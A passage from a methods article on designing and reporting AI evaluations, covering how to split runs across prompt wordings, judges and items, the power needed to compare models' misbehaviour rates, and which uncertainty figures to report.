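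Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws the design averages over. For the invoice scenario, with one item and a reliable judge, only the terms for wordings and runs matter. The table shows three ways of splitting 600 runs, using a $\tau^2$ of 0.74 and a rate of about 11%. The intervals treat $\tau$ as known.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error (log-odds) | 95% interval for the median rate |
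|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.87 | 2.2% to 40% |
| 6 | 100 | 0.37 | 5.5% to 20% |
| 60 | 10 | 0.17 | 8.0% to 14.5% |

Run-to-run noise adds about 0.017 to the variance in every row because the total number of runs is the same. With 60 wordings, noise contributes more than the choice of wording does, so adding wordings without adding runs would help little. About a third of the 60 wordings would show no bad outcomes in ten runs, so the evaluator would need a model that works directly with the counts.

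New wordings are not free, because someone has to write them and check that they ask for the same thing. If a wording costs $C_w$ and a run costs $C_r$, the most precise design for a given budget uses

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{C_w\,\sigma_R^2}{C_r\,\tau^2}}$$

runs of each wording. If preparing a wording costs as much as 50 runs, this is about 26. Expensive agent runs call for fewer repeats of each wording, and expensive human checking calls for more.

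The target also affects the design. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers an evaluator who tests $M$ items from a fixed benchmark of $N_0$ items. The variance from the choice of items includes the factor $1 - M/N_0$, so it disappears when the evaluator tests them all. Likewise, if a company has 60 templates and wants the average rate over those 60, testing every template leaves no error from the choice of wording. A claim about templates in general would still have that error.

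Comparisons between models need a separate calculation. *You Cannot Step Into the Same River Twice*, a paper on psychological research, warns that standard formulas for choosing a sample size are too optimistic because they ignore variation between studies. If τ is 0.86 and ρ is 0.5, an evaluator needs about 13 shared wordings, even with unlimited runs of each, for an 80% chance of detecting that one model's odds of misbehaving are twice another's. A standard formula applied to one wording would give a sample size of a few hundred or a few thousand runs, with no indication that more wordings are needed.

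Expanding other layers may reduce variance more than adding wordings. The earlier example with 50 items and 5 templates had a total variance of 0.067. Doubling the templates would reduce it to 0.056, while doubling the items, which takes the same number of runs, would reduce it to about 0.043.

Judges were the largest source of variance in AILuminate. Messing projects that using three judges and three judging prompts there, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Also using five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, running each question three times left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then prompts.

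Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies every layer, then using its results in a design study. In one of his applications, a pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a run eight times its size. But a pilot with three wordings can estimate τ only roughly, so the evaluator should repeat the design study with a higher and a lower value of τ before choosing a plan.

### What to report

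An interval is useful only if readers know which sources of variation it covers. Messing found that some benchmarks publish no interval and others publish one that covers only variation between reruns. In its system cards, OpenAI computes intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledges that they can be too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty. NIST asks evaluators to define the quantity they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis.

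Five entries cover most of what a reader needs to know about prompt variants. The table gives them for the six invoice wordings and for wording B alone. The prediction interval for B alone is slightly narrower on the log-odds scale only because the calculation assumes the borrowed τ is exact.

| What to report | Six wordings, 100 runs each | Wording B alone, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 13.5% (median wording 10.8%, interval 3.9% to 27%) | 5% for this wording (2.2% to 11.2%); no estimate of the mean over wordings |
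| τ, on the log-odds scale | 0.86 (0.5 to 2.7) | No estimate; 0.86 borrowed from earlier tests, with the source named |
| Prediction interval for a new wording | 0.9% to 63% | 0.4% to 40% if τ is 0.86 |
| Worst variant | F, with 31 bad outcomes in 100 runs, out of six tested | Unknown |
| How the variants were chosen | One evaluator wrote six paraphrases and reported all of them | One evaluator wrote one prompt; state whether anyone tried and discarded others |
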